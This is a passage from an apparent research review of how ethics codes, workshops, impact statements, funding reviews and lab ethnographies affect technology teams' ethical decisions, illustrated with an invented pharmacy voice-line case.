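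Codes of conduct have fared no better with software developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined being a lead developer at a new company and said what they would do in 11 situations, most adapted from dilemmas programmers had posted online. About half first read a short version of the code, with a link to the full text. The others read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company.

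The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Refusal was associated with knowing about the scandal. Nineteen students mentioned it, and none of them would have written the software.

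That last result did not come from random assignment, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But it agrees with the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, in which stories of surprising harms helped practitioners think of more harms. The main finding also has limits. With about 50 professionals in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, and McNamara and colleagues chose situations on which people disagreed, where a general code is least useful. Both groups had also read that the company took ethics seriously. Studies in other professions have had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code in front of them.

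### Help with the work at hand

Tools that direct attention to a particular dataset or feature have done better than commandments and codes, which tell people to be good in general. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that every dataset used in machine learning should come with a document that records details such as its purpose, contents and method of collection. Karen Boyd tested the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). She gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and a modelling task, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The eleven who also had a datasheet opened it, and they brought up ethical issues earlier and more often than the twelve without one.

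The number is small, and asking people to think aloud can itself prompt them to reflect. Boyd's result is still relevant to the invented pharmacy case, where nobody had looked at the speakers' ages. A datasheet would have listed them on a page the engineer had to read anyway.

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that works inside the software people use to write prompts for language models. It shows news stories about similar systems that went wrong, along with possible harms that a language model has suggested. In the evaluation, 42 Google employees listed the harms of an email summariser unaided, used one of three aids on a second product, and then listed the harms of an article summariser, again unaided. Fourteen had the full tool, fourteen a reduced version, and fourteen a document that combined Microsoft's Harm Modeling exercise with a published list of 20 kinds of harm. Those who used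 the tool became better at identifying harms by themselves and found it more useful than the existing guidance.

Participants made the last list in the same session, so it is hard to know what would remain a month later. The researchers also told them to keep only the suggested harms that they agreed with and would report to colleagues and managers. This instruction addresses whether people would speak up about the harms they notice, but telling a researcher that one would report a harm is easier than reporting it.

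*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) went further by testing what people built. The researchers had about 400 machine-learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, write a program that predicted people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. Some engineers received representative training data. The others received data that left out part of the population in a realistic way. Of these, one group also got a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and another got the reminder with a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for unrepresentative data. The researchers then compared the programs' predictions with the true scores of 20,000 people.

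The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic. It had little effect on systematic error, which is what people usually mean by bias. Engineers who understood the guide reduced this error, but most did not follow its advice, so the group with the guide wrote worse programs than the group with only the reminder. Better data helped most. About a third of its benefit came from effort, because engineers with good data worked longer and responded more to bonuses.

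This is the most informative of these experiments for a technology company, and its results are not encouraging about reflection. A reminder costs almost nothing and did some good. But if the bias is in the recordings, an engineer who thinks about bias while using them will mostly reproduce it more consistently. The pharmacy company would do better to buy less biased recordings, but that depends on a manager because it takes a budget.

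*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) examines how ethical arguments affect managers' decisions. Business decision-makers played managers choosing whether to adopt AI for hiring or lending. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to drop the AI and keep human reviewers, even when the AI would have reduced racial and gender gaps. Those who read comparisons with the existing human process tended to favour the AI. Ethical arguments can therefore change at least hypothetical decisions, but two arguments that both sound responsible can push them in opposite directions. A workshop that persuades managers has not necessarily led them to a better decision.

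### Courses

Longer training has a better record than brief reminders. Logan Watts and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?*, pooled 66 studies of ethics instruction in the sciences, with 10,069 participants, and found that courses had sizeable benefits and had improved over time. Other reviews are broadly consistent with this. *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals* covers 16 studies of training, most of which reported gains in knowledge, attitudes or competence. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online*, a paper on an undergraduate workshop in Utah, is less positive about the older literature. It reports that most studies in science and in companies show effects that are "modest at best", although recent reviews suggest improvement, and that published evaluations often omit basic details of their methods.

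Some of the difference in tone comes from what the studies measured. Evaluators can test knowledge of consent rules, or reasoning about a written case, far more easily than later changes in behaviour. Courses teach what the tests measure, and people who have just finished a course tend to do well on them. For a technology company, the gains are in noticing problems and perhaps in speaking up, since a person who has learned to name a problem can describe it to others.

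### Deciding together

The psychologist Kurt Lewin ran the classic experiment on group discussion during the Second World War, when the American government wanted households to eat more offal so that better cuts could go to the troops. He worked with six groups of Red Cross volunteers, each of 13 to 17 women. Three groups heard a lecture that linked nutrition to the war effort and supplied recipes. The other three discussed what stopped "housewives like themselves" from cooking offal, and got recipes once they were interested. At the end, the women in these discussion groups raised their hands if they would try one of the meats in the coming week.

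A week later, 3% of the women who had heard the lecture had served a meat they had never served before, compared with 32% of those in the discussion groups. The result helped to start a tradition of participatory management, and facilitators still cite it. Unlike most later studies, the experiment measured real behaviour, in this case what the women served at home.

In Lewin's method, however, the women talked, made a decision, declared it publicly and saw how many others did the same. Edith Bennett separated these steps in *Discussion, Decision, Commitment and Consensus in "Group Decision"* (1955), an experiment on whether students would volunteer as research subjects. Discussion by itself worked no better than a lecture, and raising a hand worked no better than deciding privately. The effect came from having to decide and from believing that nearly everyone else in the group had decided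 the same way.

The Pisa experiment, more than sixty years after Lewin's, points to the same mechanism, in which people change when they think their peers are changing. A good discussion that ends with "lots to think about" therefore leaves out this mechanism. A workshop modelled on Lewin's experiment would end by asking each person, in front of colleagues answering the same question, what they will do differently this week. Lewin's housewives controlled their own kitchens, but members of a product team can commit only to what is within their control. An engineer can promise to check the ages of the speakers but not to postpone the launch.

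The strongest quantitative evidence for team discussion comes from debriefs, in which a team reviews something it has just done and works out what to change. Armies call them after-action reviews, and surgical teams and aircrews use them too. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 people and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies and found an effect size of 0.79, which is large by the standards of training research.

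There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to ethics workshops. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found about the same benefit for individuals who debriefed as for teams, which suggests that the benefit comes from reviewing one's own recent actions. In a debrief, people also review an event with a known result, such as a missed target or a patient who deteriorated, against a goal that everyone shares. Most ethics exercises happen before launch, when nothing has gone wrong yet, and participants often disagree about which goal should take priority. The nearest equivalent to a debrief would be a meeting to review complaints after a product has harmed or failed somebody, but few of the toolkits take this approach.

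### What groups leave unsaid

A team's members know more between them than one person does, which could help them notice problems, but Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups can easily fail to use this knowledge. Groups of four students had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups picked the candidate the researchers had designed to be the strongest. In other groups, the researchers divided the same facts among the members, so that many of the facts in this candidate's favour were each known to only one member. These groups still had all the information between them, but fewer than a quarter picked that candidate. Members mostly discussed what they all already knew.

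Psychologists call such a situation a hidden profile. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) reviewed 25 years of experiments on hidden profiles and found that groups facing one were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Ethical problems in products often look like this. Suppose that at the pharmacy company only the engineer knows that the recordings contain hardly any older voices, and only a colleague in sales knows that most customers will be over 70. Neither fact is alarming without the other. They may never come up in a meeting, because the team will talk about the launch date, which everyone knows.

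Psychological safety should help with this, but not if a person does not realise that their fact matters. A facilitator can address the problem more directly by asking each person, before any general discussion, what they know about the users that the others may not. This is also a reason to combine individual reflection with team discussion. If people write down their concerns alone and then read them out, the group starts from what all its members have noticed, including details they would otherwise have left out as minor.

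Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned, an effect called group polarisation. David Myers and George Bishop (1970) grouped American high-school students by how racially prejudiced they were and had them discuss racial issues. The less prejudiced groups became less prejudiced, and the more prejudiced groups became more so. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of such experiments found two causes. People hear new arguments, mostly for the side that the group already favours, and they adjust their position to compare well with the others. A workshop may therefore make a team that is slightly worried about a product quite worried, while a team that thinks the risk is overblown may leave feeling vindicated and with a record of having discussed it.

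Groups may also be more utilitarian than individuals, meaning more ready to accept harm to some for a greater total benefit. Keshmirian reports this in a thesis on collective moral judgement, which also found that people would punish someone less for harm done jointly than for the same harm done alone. Some would count the first tendency as an improvement, because it may reflect more careful reasoning. In a company, it would make people readier to accept that the telephone line will fail some older callers because it saves everybody else time. The second tendency would make them less afraid to sign off on that decision.

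A team whose members agree could use language-model agents to bring in different views. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ethics Training Agents* with 45 science and engineering undergraduates. Small groups of students joined a discussion with several agents, each with its own ethical outlook, while another agent moderated. The session followed Judgment Call, a workshop game for product teams. In about 75 minutes, participants list the people a technology affects, write reviews of it in the voice of one of them, choose the most pressing problems and propose solutions. The students scored higher on ethical sensitivity after the session than before it.

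Some of that rise may come from taking the test twice. A moderator that doesn't tire is attractive to a company that has downloaded a toolkit but has no facilitator, and an agent assigned to represent older callers will do so even when the launch is close. A team might still not take the agent seriously, because its permanent role should make it even easier to discount than Hirschman's in-house dissenters.

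### From the laboratory to a manager's desk

In nearly all of these experiments, the person who reflects or talks is also the person who decides. The students in Pisa chose privately, and nobody could overrule them or learn what they had done. Lewin's volunteers bought the kidneys themselves. This design suits studies of whether people notice a problem, what they say they would choose and what they do in the next few minutes. It also fits engineering decisions that an individual controls, but it leaves out pressure from managers, sales promises and performance reviews. The Volkswagen case, from which McNamara and colleagues took one of their situations, shows why this omission matters. Software engineers there noticed the problem and raised objections with management, but the cars still went on sale.

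The studies also lack long-term follow-up. Researchers measured the main effects of the past twenty years within an hour, and Lewin's one-week check is among the longer intervals. No one checked after three months whether participants still listed more harms or whether their team had changed its template. Researchers cannot observe a changed routine, the last of the five steps, if the group disbands when the session ends.

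A large company could in principle run a better experiment by randomly assigning its product teams to hold a workshop or not, then counting the changes six months later. One difficulty is that teams talk to each other, so the untreated ones pick up some of the treatment, a problem that Cowgill and colleagues had to design around even in a bootcamp. A bigger difficulty is sample size. If a workshop doubled the share of products that get a safety-related change from 5% to 10%, which would be an excellent result, the company would need about 430 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few companies have that many. Smaller ones could count more common events that come before a product change, such as concerns that people enter in the team's ordinary bug tracker, and measure the share that somebody with a budget answers.

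## Written reflection and team workshops with real technology teams

Some of the best-documented ethics exercises took place at research conferences, at one university and inside a few large companies. Participants were thinking about their own work, so this evidence is more relevant to a technology company than puzzle scores. But it is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers rarely had a comparison group.

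### Impact statements at a conference

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a broader impact statement on its good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply. They received little other official guidance, according to Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*.

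In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, about one paragraph. Around 10% of papers in effect opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The share was 25% among theory papers and 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning. At the other extreme, OpenAI's researchers wrote 4,337 words for the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, and some members of that team had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

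Authors also tended to focus on benefits. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, but Nanayakkara and her co-authors read 300 of the statements closely and found that some researchers left out harms or denied that there were any. In a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half less than one. Ashurst and colleagues blame incentives, since nobody set a quality standard and a thorough statement took time that authors could have spent on something else.

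The requirement got most people to write something, including three-quarters of the theorists, who were allowed to skip it. It is less clear whether it made them notice anything new. The most common topics in the sample of 300 were bias, robustness and privacy, which machine-learning researchers already discussed a great deal, while only 6% of statements mentioned effects on jobs and workers. The timing was also poor, because a researcher who discovers a harm while writing up a finished project can describe it but can no longer change the data or design.

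The organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after hearing that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. One item covers whether the paper discusses negative societal impacts. Any such discussion now counts towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page to make up for this, but they can use it for something else.

They can also answer no. In *MLE Agents* (2026), on AI agents that do machine-learning engineering for recommendation systems, the answer is "No", followed by a list of risks the paper does not discuss concretely, including unsafe changes to models and unequal effects on users. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), the answer is "N/A", on the grounds that the method is itself a tool for understanding neural networks. Two papers cannot show how common such answers are. But the first is a small example of reflection that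 identified risks and then had little effect, because few readers will reach the list. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) similarly complains that a long checklist teaches researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy.

### When a reviewer objects

A written reflection might do more if somebody answered it. Reviewers for another machine-learning conference, ICLR, can flag a paper for ethics review, and ICLR publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used these records to find out what later happened to flagged research. Of 2,498 flagged submissions, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn, and the researchers traced 446 of these to a later public version. They then compared the two versions of the part that the reviewer had objected to in each paper.

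In 217 cases nothing relevant had changed. In another 153 the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. In the remaining 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing identifying details, obtaining consent or adding a safety evaluation. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 cases and found that authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper was rejected and those reviewers no longer had any say.

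The 17% could be too high, because some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for other reasons. It could also be too low, since the resubmissions would not include anyone who abandoned a project because of the flag, or who fixed the problem and had the paper accepted the first time. The interviews are of limited help, because only three of the 25 researchers invited agreed to talk. All three said peer review affects how they present their work more than what they work on.

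### Research money that waits for a reflection

At Stanford University, a large AI institute does not release a grant until the researchers have completed an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) designed the scheme and described its first year in *ESR*. Applicants send a short statement with their proposal. They name the main risks to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, set out principles for reducing them, and explain how their research design follows those principles. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and colleagues began requiring applicants to say what they would do about it.

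The institute first judges the proposals on scientific merit. At least two members of a panel of academics, from fields such as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy, then read each proposal the institute wants to fund. The panel either recommends the project or asks the researchers to respond to its concerns. In the first year it asked for a response on all six large proposals and ten of the 35 smaller ones.

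One large project planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use the system to replace teachers. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged could learn to neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the tutors with diverse groups of students. The panel approved a project on sensing stress at work on less demanding terms. Its researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper they published, but an employer could still build a version without those protections.

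Panellists raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, although the researchers had just written a statement about the risks and knew a panel would read it. One person's reflection evidently misses a lot that others can find, even under good conditions.

In a survey, 58% of researchers said that the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked to respond. Interviews with 16 researchers found fewer definite changes. Four could name something specific they had changed, and one of them was considering rebuilding a whole project on healthy buildings around privacy. Six expected the review to shape work that had barely begun, and five saw no effect. The remaining one said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

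Four out of 16 is not obviously better than the 17% at ICLR, although the two figures measure different things. Most of the Stanford projects had raised little concern, and some were too new to have changed. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how the researchers had thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few researchers had applied to this institute because it had such a review.

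The most important effect of tying the review to funding may be that everyone has to take part. All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if they had to. Such people would be missing from a voluntary workshop. The tie to funding also puts the reflection at the start of a project, when the design is still easy to change, and provides readers whose opinion matters. One engineer said that because the panel would be reading, the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its own technology so that it would not be embarrassed by missing an obvious one.

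Funding alone does not make applicants candid about possible harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) points out that large public funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, already ask applicants about the impact of their research. The funders' criteria stress public benefit, so applicants have little reason to mention harm. The Stanford scheme combines funding with a direct question about risk and a panel that replies to applicants.

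The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, and the institute kept the final decision for itself. Researchers may take the review less seriously once they learn that nobody has lost a grant because of it. The review also has less leverage once the money arrives, although its designers planned to revisit each project in its annual report. They suggest that a company could use staffing in the same way. In the invented pharmacy case, the manager would get the next engineer only after answering the question about older callers.

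### A workshop at Google

Google's Moral Imagination programme works with whole teams, for reasons Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023) gave in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*. Teams at a company like Google have a lot of autonomy and often settle on a design before senior managers see it. Ethics training may change one engineer's beliefs, but it does not enable that engineer to persuade the rest of the team. A norm can even survive after most people have privately stopped believing in it, because each assumes the others still do.

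A workshop begins when a team volunteers, usually at the suggestion of its lead, its product manager or another member. In an intake conversation, the facilitators learn about the product and the team's dynamics, agree on goals, and check that the team really wants to take part. The workshop takes one or two days, preferably with 8 to 16 people.

The workshop opens with a story about a future technology. *Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes an example set in 2034, in which a company in Dublin has learned to steer rain clouds towards a region in drought. Six weeks after the launch, the rain has washed away topsoil there, and farmers in a neighbouring country are losing their honeybees. Participants play the farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers and a United Nations spokesperson, and question one another at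 a mock public hearing. Afterwards they discuss what mattered most to each party and what each ought to do now. The facilitators' notes include lessons for real products, such as launching on a small scale first and consulting people who will bear the consequences but had no part in the design.

The team then discusses, in its own voice, which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what the team is responsible for and what it does not know. Finally, it writes what the programme calls Responsibility Objectives, which are specific things to investigate, redesign or review. These go into planning documents the team already uses, such as its objectives for the coming months or the product's list of requirements. The facilitators later check, where they can, whether the team has carried out the Responsibility Objectives.

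This design covers more of the five steps than most toolkits do. The story is meant to help people notice ethical issues, the role-play lets them practise speaking up, and the objectives are meant to turn the discussion into decisions. The team can carry out many of these decisions itself because it controls much of the technology's design.

### How the workshops go wrong

In April 2026 several of the people behind the programme published *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues), an analysis of more than 70 workshops held between 2019 and 2025 with about 1,000 participants. They used slides, worksheets, draft objectives and the facilitators' notes. The first author also observed ten workshops and interviewed facilitators and some participants. They studied the best-documented and most varied workshops closely, looking for moments when a discussion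 took off or stalled, and then checked whether the same patterns appeared in the rest.

They attribute success and failure to what they call epistemic trust, meaning that participants find the exercise credible, relevant and useful in practice. They divide it into five dimensions. The content must bear on the participants' actual work (relevance), and junior members must be able to speak and disagree (inclusivity). The team must treat the ethical questions as its own to answer (agency), regard the facilitators as competent (authority) and see the workshop as compatible with its goals (alignment).

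Lange and colleagues list 23 ways in which this trust can break down, many of which concern relevance. Some participants had sat through abstract ethics training before and expected the same again. Facilitators said that a workshop's success depended most on how well the story fit the team's project. Keeling and colleagues say the reason for using fiction is that it gives developers some distance from their work, but a story that is too distant gives them an excuse to stop listening.

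Participants also recognised problems but passed responsibility for them to others, with remarks such as "legal would need to weigh in". Sometimes they may have been right, since an engineer cannot rewrite a contract. Facilitators could lose authority through one mistake. In one workshop, the lead facilitator got a detail of the team's system wrong, and several people visibly withdrew until a colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the mistake and restated the ethical point correctly. Teams under deadline pressure tended to postpone the workshop, sometimes when they needed it most.

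Some teams that worked well together agreed too quickly and had thin discussions. But follow-up interviews showed that the teams whose members felt most comfortable expressing their views had developed the most elaborate ethical frameworks. Both findings can hold if comfort makes disagreement possible without making it likely, in which case the facilitator has to ask for disagreement.

The order in which people speak can matter a great deal. In one workshop, a senior manager took over the discussion early and presented the ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made. During time set aside for individual reflection, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat. The junior members said little. The facilitators changed the next exercise so that everyone wrote down an answer before anyone spoke, invited junior members to contribute by name, and redirected the manager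 when he began to speak for others. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that contradicted his account.

This is a practical example of individual reflection improving a team discussion. However, the account comes from the facilitators and ends that afternoon. They do not report whether the manager changed any of his decisions or how he treated the engineers the following week.

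### What remains afterwards

When a team had written its conclusions into its planning documents as specific objectives, Lange and colleagues saw signs that people kept returning to them in later project discussions. They typically saw little sign of lasting influence from workshops that ended in general discussion. This matches the results of Lewin's and Bennett's experiments on group decisions.

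This finding calls for some caution. The facilitators did not follow up systematically, and a written objective is much easier to find again than a change in how people think. Teams that were already serious about acting were probably also more willing to write objectives down. Attention in later discussions also does not show that a product changed.

In one case, a reorganisation changed a team's project after the workshop, and the team shelved its objectives. But the team had also made an internal website and a presentation for the rest of the company, which interested neighbouring teams and kept the discussion going. Documents may therefore not be the only lasting result of a workshop, though a website is much easier to ignore than a product requirement.

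Lange and colleagues conclude that team-level trust is "necessary but not sufficient" for responsible innovation. It is easy to accept that trust is not sufficient, since a team may trust its facilitators completely and still lose its objectives in a reorganisation. The facilitators also work for the same company as the participants, and no workshop can settle a conflict between the company's revenue and the public interest. The researchers acknowledge these limits, as well as the risk of co-optation when a workshop earns trust by endorsing the team's existing goals.

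Showing that trust is necessary would require studying some teams that did not trust the exercise and recording what they went on to build. The study did neither, because every team volunteered and nobody measured outcomes. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their list of failures as hypotheses. The definition is also somewhat circular, since they treat follow-up action by the team as one sign of alignment. If acting on the workshop is part of trusting it, trust will always seem necessary for action.

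Companies also get people to act responsibly without convincing them. An engineer who finds a mandatory test on older callers pointless will still run it if the release system blocks the launch until she does. But a voluntary workshop will probably change nothing if participants find it irrelevant or hostile, because they will ignore it.

### What people feel allowed to criticise

People who volunteer for a workshop may still not say what they think in it. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied "licence to critique", meaning what people in a given group feel permitted to criticise. The phrase comes from Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, who also defended corporate aspirational talk. They noticed that a sustainability standard can make some complaints legitimate while quietly ruling out others.

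Companies rarely let outsiders watch sensitive discussions, and many teams turned Widder and colleagues down. The researchers therefore asked existing teams to play a card game called What Could Go Wrong? and then interviewed nearly all the players separately about how the game compared with discussions at work. In each round, players draw a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, and match it with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts. The sixteen participants came from three company teams, one of which did ethics reviews as its job, and a group of activists who campaign about policing and prison technology.

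Employees who raised concerns at work were mostly told that these were out of scope. This response doesn't deny that a concern is valid, so nobody has to argue about it. One participant said that concerns about the climate impact of large language models fell "on deaf ears" because management had told people to use the models. Engineers dismissed other problems as edge cases that would never happen. Conversations also moved quickly towards technical fixes, which favoured measurable harms. One participant observed that a big enough ethical problem becomes a product question rather than an ethical one. Presumably it then gets a budget, which gives employees a reason to describe their concerns as product questions.

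The presence of managers also affected how freely some participants felt they could speak. During the game, one participant talked about worker exploitation and the surveillance software on company laptops, and later said she would not have raised either with managers in the room. Another found it easier to speak because nothing said there would affect the next month's pay. But the ethics reviewers played with their own manager and said they could speak freely. This may be because their job is to raise such concerns, though they may also have been reluctant to criticise their manager in an interview.

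The game did help people talk more openly. In one team, the card "Random Crashes" led a man to tell his colleagues that he had once been on a team whose robot killed its operator. His current team worked on physical systems and often discussed safety, but this had never come up.

People spoke freely because the discussion had no real consequences, and Widder and colleagues doubt that such games will change products for the same reason. A participant who had seen similar exercises said that people become defensive once the talk turns to their own projects. The researchers think the more realistic benefit is that players find allies. One participant learned who her allies were "in this fight". Another had stopped discussing subjects such as job losses with certain colleagues because she assumed they were not interested, but she changed her mind about them after hearing them play.

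Nobody followed up months later to see whether the allies had done anything together or whether a product had changed. The pessimism about products and the optimism about allies therefore both rest on what 16 people said shortly after a game. Still, the mechanism is believable, and it bears on the Google programme, whose participants have the same freedom when they begin with imaginary clouds but lose it when they end by making commitments about their own product. If Widder and colleagues are right, participants should become less candid at that point.

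### Stories for the unconvinced

All these teams were willing to talk about ethics. Nahar and colleagues were interested in people who were not, such as the data scientists they had observed. One of them, asked directly about possible concerns with a project, immediately said there were none. The researchers suspected that news coverage had taught practitioners to think of AI harm as a matter of race and gender, so that those whose systems seemed unrelated to either thought they had nothing to consider.

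Their remedy was the surprising stories of harm already mentioned, which a program writes with a language model. The program starts from a description of the system and a list of harm types, looks for affected people whom a developer might overlook, and discards the more predictable plots. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. During the annual shareholders' meeting, the lift traps the one employee who depends on it.

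The researchers recruited participants for a study of machine-learning evaluation in general, to avoid attracting only responsible AI enthusiasts. Each of the 29 practitioners first completed one part of Microsoft's impact assessment unaided, for a project of their own. They then completed another part after reading either these surprising stories or ordinary ones that the same model had written from a simple prompt.

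Participants given ordinary stories spent 7.5 minutes on the first part and 8.3 on the second, while those given surprising stories spent 5.4 and 16.6. The surprising-story group therefore spent twice as long on the second part as the other group, so the tenfold difference that Nahar and colleagues report in their summary makes sense only as a comparison of how much the time increased. The surprising-story group also added 1.4 new categories of harm on average, against 0.3 in the other group. Practice cannot explain the gap, because both groups read their stories in the second part. Some of the extra time may have gone on reading, since participants could ask for more stories, and one person spent 31 minutes on five of them.

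The change was clearest among people who had started out dismissive. One participant who worked on code generation said the field's societal harms were very low and listed none in the first part. After reading the stories, this person still found them implausible, but conceded that the system might work poorly on code written by non-English speakers, and had not realised that this was a responsible-AI problem. The few participants who already championed responsible AI changed little.

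Two months later the researchers emailed 25 of the participants to ask what they had done since. Nine replied. All six who had read the surprising stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, setting stricter standards for data labelling or adding safety checks before training. The three who had read ordinary stories reported no definite change, though one had passed on what they learned to a responsible-AI team. People who have made changes are more likely to answer such an email, and nobody checked the replies. Still, these are among the few reports in this literature of individual reflection leading to a changed product or routine, and they came from people who had control over the data or process they changed.

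It is unclear how long such stories would keep working. A language model rated 98% of the ordinary stories as relevant to the system in question but only 89% of the surprising ones, and the researchers admit that some of the surprising ones were too dramatic. Data scientists who had tired of headlines about biased algorithms could also tire of fictional disasters, especially if they had to read them at every quarterly review. Participants read the stories with a researcher present but no colleagues, so the study does not show whether they would have been as frank in front of their managers.

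## Long observation inside organisations

Workshop reports usually don't cover what happens afterwards, and in interviews people describe their workplace as they remember it, or as they want an outsider to see it. A researcher who stays for months can find out what happened to the ideas from a workshop. She can also notice things that nobody would think to mention, such as who rolls their eyes when a junior colleague asks for help.

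Observation sometimes provides the only record of what people in an organisation did. In 2002, American hospitals were preparing for a rule that limited the working hours of trainee surgeons. At two of them, the directors of surgery chose not to ask trainees for time sheets, because the regulator could have demanded to see the sheets before the new system worked. Kellogg (2009), in *Operating Room*, could still establish what the trainees did because she had spent at least 20 hours a week in each hospital for eight months, by day and by night.

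Such access takes time and help from others. According to MIT News, Kellogg's research took more than two years and included a third hospital, and her husband and other relatives helped to cover for her. Other researchers gain access by joining the staff or working alongside it. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) reports on a city government where Rattay worked as a designer. *The social dynamics of ethical decision-making in a corporate entity* (Baljević, Prior and Dovey) draws on Baljević's 18 months as an employee of a global property company. An insider hears more, but her colleagues may not know whether they are talking to a workmate or a researcher, and she has a stake in the outcome.

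### Two laboratories

Lee, Gans and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics as a rare bird*, wanted to watch engineers make ethical decisions in their ordinary work, and then help them make better ones. They chose a university laboratory with about 70 members, mainly in materials and mechanical engineering, where people talked all the time. One morning, for example, the professor went to get coffee and asked a student how his work was going, and soon several colleagues had gathered round the student's screen to discuss his results.

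Over three months one of the researchers recorded 19 meetings, conversations and training sessions, and heard no discussion of engineering ethics. One team was building a device to connect to the nervous system and would eventually have to test it on people. Its members talked a lot about how to make doctors understand the device, but not about those tests or what patients would pay. When another team presented an idea for gene editing, the audience asked many questions about the technology and its uses and none about whether anyone should object to it.

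The researchers then gave up waiting and started asking. They borrowed four questions from Socio-Technical Integration Research, a method in which a social scientist or humanities scholar joins a laboratory, usually for about 12 weeks, and repeatedly asks its members what they are doing, why, how else they could do it and who might be affected. The aim is to get researchers to reconsider their choices while the work is still under way. Lee and colleagues put the questions only once, to 15 volunteers, because they wanted to disturb the laboratory as little as possible. Most of the volunteers could not name another way of doing their work. By the researchers' account only one person raised ethics of his own accord, and he was a business associate helping to found a company. (Another volunteer did mention an "ethical limitation" on implanting devices in the body.)

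Six leading members of the laboratory also joined an hour-long discussion of engineers' responsibilities. They talked willingly, but they thought responsibility lay with managers, since engineers get only the information they need for their own part of the job. Lee and colleagues concluded that the engineers did not see ethics as part of their daily work, though they were not indifferent to it.

After the first week the observer usually came only once a week, so she missed most of what people said. Engineers may also deal with moral questions under other names, such as safety or quality. Still, staff in the property company gave a similar account. One said that data ethics had "never been talked about" in the teams he or she had worked with. A single interview leaves out the part of Socio-Technical Integration Research most likely to change anything, the repeated visits to ask again. Lee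 and colleagues did not seek or report a change in the laboratory's practice.

For *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies*, Shilton (2011) spent several years studying an influential engineering laboratory that worked on participatory sensing, in which people use their phones to collect data about themselves. The laboratory's members came to agree that privacy, consent, equity and the deletion of old data mattered, and then built these values into technical features. The practices that made this possible were what Shilton calls values levers, ordinary design activities that open a conversation about social values and help a team agree to treat them as design criteria. According to MITH's *Finding Values Levers*, a summary of a talk she gave at the University of Maryland, leaders and advocates inside a laboratory can strengthen these levers.

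The company in the invented pharmacy case might require every engineer to have an older relative place an order on the test line before launch. This would be a values lever, although nobody would call it an ethics exercise. It does not depend on anyone remembering to think about ethics, which is an advantage if Lee and colleagues are right that engineers overlook occasions for ethical discussion.

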